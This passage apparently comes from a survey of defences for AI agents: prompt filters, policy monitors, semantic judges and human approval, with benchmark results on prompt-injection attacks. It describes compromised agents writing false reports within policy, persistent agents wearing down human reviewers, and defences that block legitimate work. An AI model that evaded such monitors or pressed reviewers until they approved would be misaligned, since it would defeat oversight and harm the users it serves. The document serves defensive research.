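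In this example, the wrapper could turn every riskier prompt x into 1 − x, which is safe, so it would fail only on the prompt exactly at the threshold. If the model's response to that prompt is harmless, the theorem has no practical consequence. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region of unsafe prompts stays unsafe if risk rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it.

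The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, but the theorem assumes a connected space of prompts, in which one can move from any prompt to any other without a jump. Real prompts don't meet this assumption because they are strings of tokens, and changing a token is a jump. For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves only that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must map at least two different prompts to the same one. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with the same harmless message does this, and the result does not rule out that such a filter is complete.

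Wrappers can also easily be discontinuous. Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, classifiers that only accept or reject, filters on the model's output, and human review. In their test on a grid of risk scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of the 82 scored cells were unsafe without a wrapper. A discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts far enough across the grid left none unsafe. The theorem assumes that the risk score is computed correctly, which is difficult in practice.

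*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if time-lock puzzles exist, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter with sufficiently less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Time-lock puzzles are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them.

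This is an existence result about specially constructed models, so it doesn't establish that any deployed model has such prompts or how common they would be. It also doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model. Still, it is a reason not to expect a complete guarantee from a small classifier that screens input for a much larger model, a popular arrangement because the classifier takes little compute to run.

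### Limits inside the model

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training a model to separate instructions from data can't guarantee that it will do so. They define a requirement called semantic-faithful control, under which decisions such as whether to refuse a request or authorise a tool may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on irrelevant differences in how it is written. For example, a request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain text or in an unusual encoding.

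The argument has three premises. First, the model converts trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation, which doesn't reliably mark where the text came from. Second, untrusted text influences the internal states that determine the model's decisions. Third, training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to write the same thing.

The paper makes the first premise precise with total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of

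½ × (1 − TV).

If the distance between the two distributions of internal representations is 0.8, even the best detector will be wrong 10% of the time. Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, which means the distributions don't overlap. Overlap is proven for individual tokens, since words like "the" and "help" appear in both kinds of text, but it is assumed for the richer representations deeper in the model.

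Correct behaviour on a finite set of training examples doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on a new one, so training alone can't certify that a model meets the requirement. This limit is important to anyone who wants a guarantee. But the paper's further conclusion, that the model must fail on some new example, doesn't follow, because a model may get every new example right. A model with the same architecture that refused every tool call would meet the requirement perfectly.

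Its own experiment illustrates the difference. Two small open models were each given five known kinds of prompt injection, and both refused the harmful request every time, although the wording of their answers changed. Refusing five known kinds of attack is little evidence of safety, but it also doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

Pant and colleagues exempt models with the separation built into their structure and systems in which an external policy engine decides which tools the model may use. Their result therefore doesn't cover a monitor outside the model that compares calls with a manifest. But if the monitor uses a semantic judge that reads untrusted text, the judge is the kind of model the paper describes, and training can't certify it either.

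### Certifying a program before it runs

Agents increasingly write programs and submit them for execution, so the limits from computability theory apply directly. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether a program may run. Each approval or rejection needs a certificate, which is evidence that another program can check in finite time. If a program opens a forbidden file, the certificate could be the number of steps it runs before doing so. Pérez-Acle asks which rules allow a certificate for every violation, and which allow one for every program that complies.

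| Rule | Certificate for every violation? | Certificate for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, within a fixed number of steps and for a limited set of inputs | Yes | Yes |

The first row is asymmetric because a violation happens at a definite step, while compliance means that no later step will ever break the rule. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century.

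When a policy forbids leaking a secret, even a violation can be impossible to certify. Suppose a program runs twice with different secrets, and the first run has published a number while the second has published nothing. However long an observer waits, the second run may still publish the same number, so the difference between the runs doesn't prove a leak.

Accepting more certificates still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate would make this program unsafe, so the rules can't certify it. The search therefore never ends and the program never performs the operation, so it is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks the certificates.

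A time limit makes every question in the table decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for that long in isolation. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in the worst case. If it were, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, all within the time limit.

These arguments concern worst cases, which ordinary programs rarely resemble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and excluded those whose behaviour remained unresolved. About 1.6% of the rest were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But an attacker who knows the length of the test can write a program that does nothing unsafe until the test has ended.

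None of the rules in the table mentions intent, so these limits, like Rice's theorem, don't set it apart from other properties.

### Ways out

Proposition 1 makes one exception, for formal input languages. Instead of asking an agent to "compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", a caseworker could fill in a form with fields for the data, the purpose and the recipients. Each entry would have a fixed meaning, so a program could check the request exactly against a written rule. The language must also be simple enough to analyse, unlike Python, which is formal but fully subject to Rice's theorem.

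A form removes ambiguity, but an agent that intends to sell the data can still falsely enter "outreach" as the purpose. The entry protects the data only if it restricts what the agent can do next, for example by limiting delivery to a list of registered community groups.

Giving the agent less authority reduces the damage from its mistakes, even if it misjudges as many emails as before. The two-world theorem limits the probabilities of two mistakes but not the damage they do. If the agent can pay at most $50 to a new payee without further checks, a thief who fools it gets $50 instead of $240. If the bank holds the payment for a day, the user may have time to cancel it. Bhatia and Neuman similarly suggest requiring more confidence for less reversible actions.

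The remaining option is to accept false rejections. Pérez-Acle observes that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable set A that contains everything it is obliged to admit, O, and nothing outside the permitted programs, P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The Linux kernel uses this approach for eBPF, small programs that run inside the operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. The share of safe programs rejected depends on how crude the test is. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on very small machines, the simplest safety test rejected any machine that contained the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

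The same idea applies to single actions, where P contains the actions that serve the user and O contains those the agent must be able to take. No suitable set A exists if an action in O looks exactly like one outside P. For example, suppose a bank promises to pay every genuine new plumber at an address received by email, and never to pay a thief. It can keep this promise only by obtaining evidence that distinguishes the plumbers from the thieves, such as a phone call. Otherwise, it has to remove these payments from O and let some plumbers wait.

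## Writing intent down as rules a monitor can check

A monitor can check a rule such as "at most $240, in a single payment" without information about why the user wants to pay. Such a rule captures only part of the user's request. Depending on the system, a developer, the user or another model chooses which part to capture and writes the rule.

### From a request to rules

Take the plumber again: "Pay my plumber the $240 I owe her. Her payment address is in her last email." A monitor's rules can restrict which tools the agent calls, which arguments it passes to them and which resources it reaches. For this request, they might read:

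- The agent may read emails from the address saved for the plumber in the user's contacts.
- It may make one payment of exactly $240, to a payment address that appears in the latest of those emails.
- The monitor blocks every other call.

| Words in the request | What the monitor checks | What the rules lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | The agent calls the payment tool once | Whether to try again if the payment fails |
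| "my plumber" | The sender matches a saved contact | Whether the plumber wrote the email |
| "the $240" | The amount is 240 | Nothing |
| "I owe her" | Nothing | Whether the debt exists, or the user has already paid it |
| "Her payment address" | The address appears in the email | Whether the account is hers |
| "in her last email" | The email is the latest from that sender | Whether the user had a different email in mind |

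The rule preserves the amount but omits "I owe her." If the user kept a list of unpaid invoices, another rule could capture part of that condition.

These rules stop the agent from paying $2,400, paying an account named on a web page, or forwarding the emails to a stranger. They still allow a payment to a thief who has broken into the plumber's email account, because the second rule accepts any payment address in the right email.

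The rules' author also had to judge which contact "my plumber" refers to, and whether "last" means the latest email when the user made the request or when the agent opened the inbox. A monitor can enforce either version exactly, but if a forged email arrives between those two times, only the earlier cut-off excludes it.

### Rules from developers and users

A developer writes rules once for every user, which suits an organisation's policies, such as an airline's rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets. Hong and colleagues implemented this rule for a benchmark agent whose cancellation tool took only a ticket number. To check ownership, they added the customer's ID as an argument and compared it with the owner on record. Six of the agent's 16 tools needed extra arguments for such checks. The comparison is exact, but if the model supplies the customer's ID, a manipulated model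 could supply the ticket owner's ID instead. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

A developer cannot know in advance what a particular user will want, but users can set their own limits and sign them. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorisation. According to Bhatia and Neuman, it binds the amount, the merchant and a time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that cryptography enforces them. If a user signs for up to $100 at one shop this week and asks for running shoes, the signature protects the $100 limit but can't stop the agent from buying the wrong size. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but object to the name, which could lead auditors and regulators to believe that checking intent is a solved problem.

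In Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts a session declares an intent specification, which the agent cannot change afterwards. The specification lists the resources and types of action that the task needs. It can also forbid particular resources or restrict an action to particular resources. It includes a one-sentence statement of the objective, but the monitor's exact matching uses only the lists.

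In Muruaga's tests of a fully compromised model, the specification cut the success rate of destruction attempts from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attempts from 90.5% to 12.1%. Across all attack types, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of those 18, the attacker used a type of action that the user's task also needed. Most of these 14 added a calendar event during a task that allowed the agent to write, and the monitor could not distinguish the attacker's event from one the user wanted.

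A declared intent can also loosen other rules. Muruaga's monitor forbids certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading a document and then sending a message outside the company, but it can allow a pair if the specification explicitly authorises both actions. A user who asks the agent to send a report to a client needs this exception. But if the specification authorises both actions by mistake, the monitor no longer protects against that pair.

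All of Muruaga's checks together lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve high-impact actions. Each group of tasks needed its own keywords for deriving the intent, so the results depend partly on how well Muruaga chose those keywords.

### Rules written by a model

Few users would list the permitted resources for every task, so several systems have a model write the rules. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, creates a policy for each task from trusted context and enforces it with a deterministic check, according to Narisetty and colleagues. In Progent, which T. Shi, J. He and colleagues presented the same year, a model writes rules about tools and their arguments and can revise them as the agent reads tool results.

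Revision helps with open-ended requests such as "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", but it also lets text in the to-do list influence the rules. Muruaga reports that a newer version of Progent uses a solver to compare each revision with the current policy. Revisions that narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, and those that widen them need approval.

In both systems, the semantic judgement happens when a model writes or revises the policy, rather than at each action. If the model turns the plumber request into "payments up to $2,400", the monitor enforces that limit perfectly.

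Writing a policy in advance instead of judging each action changes how errors accumulate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of actions, a policy writer gets 5% of policies wrong, and each task has one policy and 20 actions. If the judge's errors are independent, it has about a 64% chance of making at least one in a task. The policy writer makes a mistake in only 5% of tasks, but each mistake can affect all 20 actions. The writer's error rate is probably higher than the judge's, since anticipating 20 actions is harder than judging one. Still, a person can read the policy before the agent starts, and text that an attacker introduces later cannot influence it unless the system allows revisions.

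*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds checks on the model that writes the policy. This model translates the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into the policy language Cedar. A program checks the result for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model judges whether the policy matches the original documents, and the first model revises it using feedback from both checks. The pipeline still relies on a model's judgment because the program doesn't compare the policy's meaning with that of the documents.

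Good coverage can be hard to tell from over-blocking. Mondl and colleagues applied their policy to recorded runs of a medical-records assistant. The policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the assistant tried to change a record during an ordinary task, depending on which tools and checks the assistant had. Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that the policy covers more of the source document than earlier hand-written checks did, but a rule that forbade every change would have blocked 100% of these runs.

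Two of the rules that blocked most often required the assistant to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. A live assistant might have complied after the first refusal and finished the task, but a recording can't respond. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much useful work the assistant could still do under the policy, but they warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

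### Progent's results

T. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. A model wrote the policies in these tests. According to Muruaga, the reported rate was zero with hand-written policies.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent reproduction on AgentDojo. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They combined eight user tasks from each of three settings with all the attacks for that setting, and ran the test three times. The table shows averages, with task completion measured while the agent was under attack.

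| Setting | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the office workspace, it halved the number of completed tasks, even though no attack had succeeded there without it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and then reviewed it as the agent made tool calls.

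Narisetty and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of Progent. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, and they acknowledge that it may have been weak. Progent's developers had found rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% in their own tests of adaptive attacks with GPT-4o. The reproduction covers one small agent model and one adaptive attack design, and it has not been peer reviewed. It also leaves out AgentDojo's travel tasks, on which the model got stuck in very long loops.

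Progent seems to reduce task completion much less when the agent runs on a stronger model. Muruaga ran Progent with hand-written policies and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent completed 88.5% of the office tasks. An undefended agent in the same setup completed 96.2%, so the loss was about 8 points, compared with 28 in the reproduction. The two setups differ in several ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a better agent from that of better policies.

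AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, re-evaluated Progent and CaMeL and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, found problems with how the defences assigned policies and with their blocking of legitimate work. Such problems would be expected when a task's later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way, because the policy writer has less information at the start.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

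Hong and colleagues measured how many written requirements a program can enforce exactly. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Forty-nine gave the agent no policy at all, and 19 gave only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Only seven had verifiable requirements, and two of those had rules that applied only to particular tasks.

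Sometimes no rule could be recovered from the benchmark's own answers. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent had to refuse to say whether a potential customer counted as "qualified" in light of recent discussions, but had to answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no consistent privacy rule fits both.

For the next stage, Hong and colleagues chose two policies from existing benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They added a third policy, written by language models with the help of an automated hazard analysis, for a medical-records assistant. They broke the policies into separate requirements and set aside those that only gave information or that the agent could not fulfil. For each remaining requirement, they asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce it.

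| Mechanism | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| Check on a tool call | Only the ticket's owner can cancel it |
| Output schema | The model must write a valid tool call or a message to the customer |
| Order of events | No other tool works until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Data about other passengers never reaches the agent |
| User confirmation | A program asks the customer to confirm a cancellation |
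| Response template | The customer sees a fixed summary after a cancellation |

The mechanisms could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. Of the 93, 88 needed only simple mechanisms, most often a check on a tool call. The other five, all from the medical policy, needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information.

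The requirements that were hard to translate into rules mostly concerned conversation and interpretation. Some set the agent's tone, forbade it to make things up, or prescribed the order in which it should ask for information. Others depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program has no exact way to check whether the customer has done so.

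Developers can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that a program can check it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But this rule would keep the tools blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay". To enforce the order of questions, a developer could instead split the booking process among several agents, which takes more work but keeps more of the original requirement.

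The 74% figure counts rules, so a ban on leaking patient data counts as much as a rule about formatting. It also depends on the researchers' own classification and on only three policies. Nearly half of the 126 requirements came from the medical policy, and the first prompt for that policy asked for verifiable rules. Without that policy, the share would be 59 of 69, or 86%. More importantly, all three policies describe agents with narrow jobs. The figure is good evidence that companies can enforce much of what they already write in their policies, but it doesn't show how much of an everyday request to a general assistant could be turned into rules a monitor can check.

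### When blocking improves the work

Progent's rules lowered task completion in the reproduction, but exact checks can also raise it. Hong and colleagues wrote a set of checks and ran agents with and without them. Without the checks, 20% to 78% of runs broke at least one enforceable rule, even though the prompt contained the whole policy. With them, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks, from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks, and only from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps because the agent can see which rule it broke and try something else.

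The four checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the model completed in all five attempts rose more, from 8% to 26%. The stronger GPT-5.2 gained less, with its success rate rising from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

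The airline's tools allow forbidden changes, and one such change can make the task fail. A check that blocks the change lets the agent try again. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already block many forbidden changes, and adding checks brought no improvement.

This also helps explain the contrast with Progent. In the airline tasks, the policy that supplies the rules also determines which outcomes count as correct, so an accurate rule should never block the right solution. Progent's policy writer has to predict what each new task will require, and a wrong prediction can block a necessary step.

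Hand-written rules can be wrong too. The researchers behind *Reason Less, Verify More* compared each blocked call with a reference solution to the task.

| Check | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the change respect the baggage allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

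The baggage check was deterministic, but 95% of its refusals blocked a change that was part of the correct solution. A deterministic check with the wrong rule can therefore have a higher rate of false alarms than many semantic judges.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

Comparing blocked calls with correct solutions reveals rules that are too strict. It is less useful for finding missing rules, because a test exposes one only if some task happens to need it. *Tether* uses mathematical proof to look for such gaps in policies for agents that work in a command terminal.

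The policy's author states a condition that should never occur, and the system tries to prove that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can lead to it. In one of the paper's examples, each file and network address is labeled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from least to most confidential. The monitor also keeps a label T for the agent's working memory and raises it to match the most confidential thing the agent has read. The forbidden condition is that T exceeds Sensitive.

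Tether reduces everything a command does to 11 kinds of action. Only two of them can raise T: reading a resource, and receiving data from the network. If the source has the label σ, the new value is

T′ = T ⊔ σ.

Suppose the policy allows both actions only when σ ⊑ Sensitive. If T ⊑ Sensitive before an action, then T′ ⊑ Sensitive after it, because the join of two labels at or below Sensitive is also at or below Sensitive. T starts at the lowest label, so by induction it always stays at or below Sensitive. If the policy had a rule for reading files but none for the network, the proof would fail, because receiving data from a Secret address would violate T ⊑ Sensitive in a single step.

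*Tether* also uses Lean to prove some properties of every policy in its language. For example, adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A policy can also require a second policy, in which case the monitor allows an action only if both policies allow it. These properties matter as policies grow, because a person could easily overlook how two rules interact. The policy used in the paper's tests combines four smaller ones, with 24 rules in total.

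On two benchmarks of coding agents, this policy blocked every attack that the developers considered in scope, and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, where the agent's purpose matters most. It also excludes attacks through services that the system can't trace. Every task used the same rules, but the initial labels varied, so someone still had to decide which files were sensitive.

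A policy that blocks everything would also pass this kind of proof, so developers also need to run legitimate tasks to check that the policy allows them. Both methods depend on a person knowing what the right outcome is. For the plumber's payment, a proof could show that the agent never pays more than $240 in total, but not that the contact saved as "plumber" is the one the user owes.

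## Combining exact checks, judges and human approval

A monitor can cap the plumber's payment at $240, and a semantic judge can then estimate whether the contact saved as "plumber" is the person the user owes. The way the system combines the two results determines whether the $240 limit still holds.

### Which verdict wins

Let E be the set of actions that the exact check allows, and J the set that the judge allows. If an action needs both approvals, the agent can take only the actions in

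E ∩ J ⊆ E.

The judge can remove actions from E but never add any, so an attacker who controls the judge still can't get a $2,400 payment through. The order of the checks doesn't affect this result, but running the exact check first saves some calls to the judge.

If the judge can override a block, the agent can take any action in E ∪ J, and a single mistake by the judge can release the $2,400. Letting a judge set the limit creates the same risk less visibly, because the limit's protection then depends on the judge's accuracy. A person who can approve blocked actions weakens the guarantee in the same way, so a limit that must always hold can't have an override.

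### How errors add up

Requiring every layer's approval can only reduce false acceptances, but false rejections add up. A good action fails if any layer rejects it, so the combined rate of false rejection is at least that of the worst layer and can be as high as the sum of all the rates. If layer i wrongly rejects a share fᵢ of good actions, and the layers err independently, the combined rate is

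1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ).

If three layers each reject 1% of good actions, together they reject about 3%. If a task takes 20 actions and errors are independent across actions, about 45% of tasks will have at least one false rejection, compared with 18% for a single layer. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recover from a block.

### SentinelAgent's benchmark

SentinelAgent requires approval from every layer. Patil tested its intent, permission and output checks separately and together on a benchmark of 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 legitimate.

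| Checks switched on | Attacks stopped (of 150) | Legitimate scenarios blocked (of 366) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with the off-the-shelf model | 20 | 0 |
| Permissions | 130 | 0 |
| Outputs | 20 | 0 |
| Permissions and outputs | 150 | 0 |
| All three | 150 | 0 |

The permission and output checks stop every attack without the intent check, so adding it does not raise the measured detection rate. This contradicts the preprint's claim that each layer catches attacks the others miss. Patil says elsewhere that the intent check is meant to stop some attacks before the service issues a token. However, this check takes up most of the time needed to verify a delegation.

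The perfect score also reflects how Patil built the test. Patil designed both the attacks and the defence, and acknowledges constructing each category of attack so that one of the three checks could catch it. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 97.5% to 100% for the detection rate, but the 150 attacks are not a random sample of those an agency will face, so the interval is not a reliable estimate of detection in practice. A further 45 attacks by what Patil calls an independent red team also failed. They tested whether the service could be made to mistake one call or output for another, so their failure is useful evidence about the code but not about harmful uses of permitted calls.

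An attack succeeds if it uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of output and has an innocent description. Patil concedes this, but the benchmark has no category for such attacks. If 50 were added, for a total of 200 attacks, and the intent check caught 13% of them, as it did with the paraphrased requests, the system would stop about 78% of the total. The few new detections would all come from the intent check, so the benchmark omits the only cases that could show whether that check adds anything.

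### What "graceful degradation" counts

Patil also offers a "graceful degradation" theorem: if an attacker evades one of SentinelAgent's seven properties, the other six still confine the attacker to a strictly smaller set of actions than an unrestricted agent has. The proof enumerates cases in a model where each agent has 11 possible actions. In that model, evading any one property leaves the attacker with at most one action, which Patil describes as a 90.9% reduction.

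The figure counts actions without weighing their harm. In the disability-benefit example, the decision agent's job is to issue decisions, so if its intent check fails, it could wrongly reject every claim it handles while making only permitted calls and returning valid results. That might be only one of 11 actions, even though it is the one that would deprive citizens of their income.

A companion theorem covers attackers who evade several properties at once. Patil finds that at least one of the seven properties still holds in each of the 2⁷ − 2 = 126 cases where an attacker evades some but not all of them. This is true by definition. The remaining property might be forensic reconstructibility, which doesn't block anything.

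The useful part of the argument is the intersection rule, which requires both the agent's permissions and the intent check to allow an action. If the intent check wrongly approves sending data outside, an agent without permission to send it still can't. The protection this gives depends on how much harm the agent can do with the permissions it has.

### Attacks that stay within policy

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured what passes a strict monitor when real models run behind it. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools, which could read emails, write files and change settings on industrial equipment. A separate program judged each run by its effects, independently of the defences.

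The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. With each model, every defence was tested on 156 attacks and 78 harmless runs. The strictest monitor allowed only the calls that the current task needed and restricted where confidential data could go. The judge was the agent's own model, prompted to detect injected instructions in text that the software had marked as untrusted.

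| Defence | Attacks succeeding, 1.5B | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B | Attacks succeeding, 7B | Harmless tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Marked text and judge | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Strictest monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Strictest monitor, marked text and judge | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

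With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger model in 84%. Of the 156 attacks, 2 succeeded with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All the successes came from one task, in which the user asked for a report on pressure readings and the agent wrote a false one. The monitor's rules permitted writing the report, so it did not block the false version. If the attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, as the totals suggest, the larger model wrote the false report in all 12 runs of that task.

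The figures are low partly because of the test's design. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the monitor's list of permitted calls also defined which actions the test counted as authorised. In practice, a policy writer would have to work out that list and would sometimes get it wrong. In simulations, they removed rules at random and measured the worst harm that a fully compromised model could do, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose from 0.69 with a complete policy to 1.62 with 80% of the rules and 5.32 with 40%. Adding human review lowered the last figure only to 4.43.

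The quality of the checks also mattered, even among deterministic monitors. In another test, 33 variations of the attacks could do damage if no defence stopped them. A monitor that checked only the tool's name would have admitted 27 of these, one with a simple check on arguments 18, one with a more careful check 6, and the strictest 1.

On the larger model, the judge alone did better than the strictest monitor because it also stopped the false reports. Adding the judge to the monitor therefore closed the monitor's only gap, with no measurable downside. On the smaller model, adding it cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 71% to 44%, which is a good reason to measure a judge's effect again whenever the model changes. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the judge's perfect score doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

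### People as judges

When a monitor can't decide whether to allow an action, many systems ask a person. Human approval is a semantic judgment, and its error rate changes over the day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, testers failed to block most of the dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence of carelessness. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic judge's block rate stayed level.

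Hyrax also cites Anthropic's figure that users reject 39% of plans. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, it suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated approval prompts. Asking users to approve a whole plan or a short written policy once may therefore achieve more than asking them to approve each step.

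Limits on the number of requests protect the reviewer from a persistent agent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests when fresh and fewer as requests pile up. With no monitor in place, a compromised model that kept asking eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Even if the simulated reviewer never tired, it succeeded in 92.6% of runs, because a small chance of a mistake recurs with each request. A fixed limit, after which the system refuses all further requests, changed the result considerably:

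| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% |
| No limit | 100% |

The limit is an exact check because the monitor only has to count, but it did little to replace the other checks. In the simulation, no severe action got through with the strictest monitor, with or without a reviewer. The researchers assumed the reviewer's behaviour throughout and didn't test these settings on people.

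The simulation also suggests which actions to send for review. Asking a person to review the most severe actions did not improve on the strictest monitor, which had already blocked the bad ones. Asking for review of permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and required about 0.6 requests per harmless task.

### Reversibility and the decision to ask

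Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main factor in setting a judge's threshold, because it determines whether a mistake has any remedy. The plumber's payment illustrates why. Suppose that the judge estimates a probability q that the address is a thief's. A wrong payment loses $240, and a wrong refusal causes $10 worth of inconvenience. Asking the user takes $1 worth of attention, and the user fails to notice a share m of the thefts but never refuses a genuine payment. The expected costs are:

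- paying without asking: 240q
- asking: 1 + 240mq
- refusing: 10(1 − q).

The best choice has the lowest cost. If the bank can reverse the payment and the user always notices the theft in time, the loss might be $2 instead of $240.

| Loss from a wrong payment | Thefts the user misses when asked | Pay if q is below | Ask if q is between | Refuse if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% and 15.5% | 15.5% |
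| $240 | 80% | 2.1% | 2.1% and 4.5% | 4.5% |
| $2 | 20% | 62.5% | 62.5% and 86.5% | 86.5% |

It is worth asking an attentive user to approve an irreversible payment even when theft is unlikely. If the user has stopped reading the requests, asking helps in a much narrower range of cases. The agent can usually make a reversible payment without asking. The amounts are invented, and the calculation needs a trustworthy estimate of q, which an attacker will try to distort.

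Simpler policies ignore the confidence estimate for the most serious actions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that a person review every high-impact action, however confident the system is, and that low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. This removes the risk that a judge will approve something irreversible because it is confident but wrong. The system still needs a written list of high-impact actions, and each entry takes some of the reviewer's attention.

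### When a correct block costs the user

Bhatia and Neuman describe a case in which a monitor follows the rules when it blocks an action, but the block still harms the user. A user asks an agent to rent an apartment. The agent is allowed to send the documents that the application requires and to pay a holding deposit, which takes the apartment off the market but is lost if the application fails. After the agent has paid, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The monitor correctly stops the user's agent from sending this data and ends the task, so the user loses the deposit.

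A person in the same position could negotiate, or decide that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the system to explain what it has completed and what it can and can't undo, and to let the user choose before it gives up. This would in effect let the user override the monitor, which seems reasonable when the rule protects the user's own documents but would not be if the rule protected somebody else's.

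Bhatia and Neuman also propose that every permission to do something costly should include instructions for undoing it. An agent at another company could then cancel a pending charge even if it had no part in the original plan. Macaroons, for instance, have no standard place for such instructions. Such instructions would not recover the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery could tempt developers to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes. They argue from examples and don't measure either effect.

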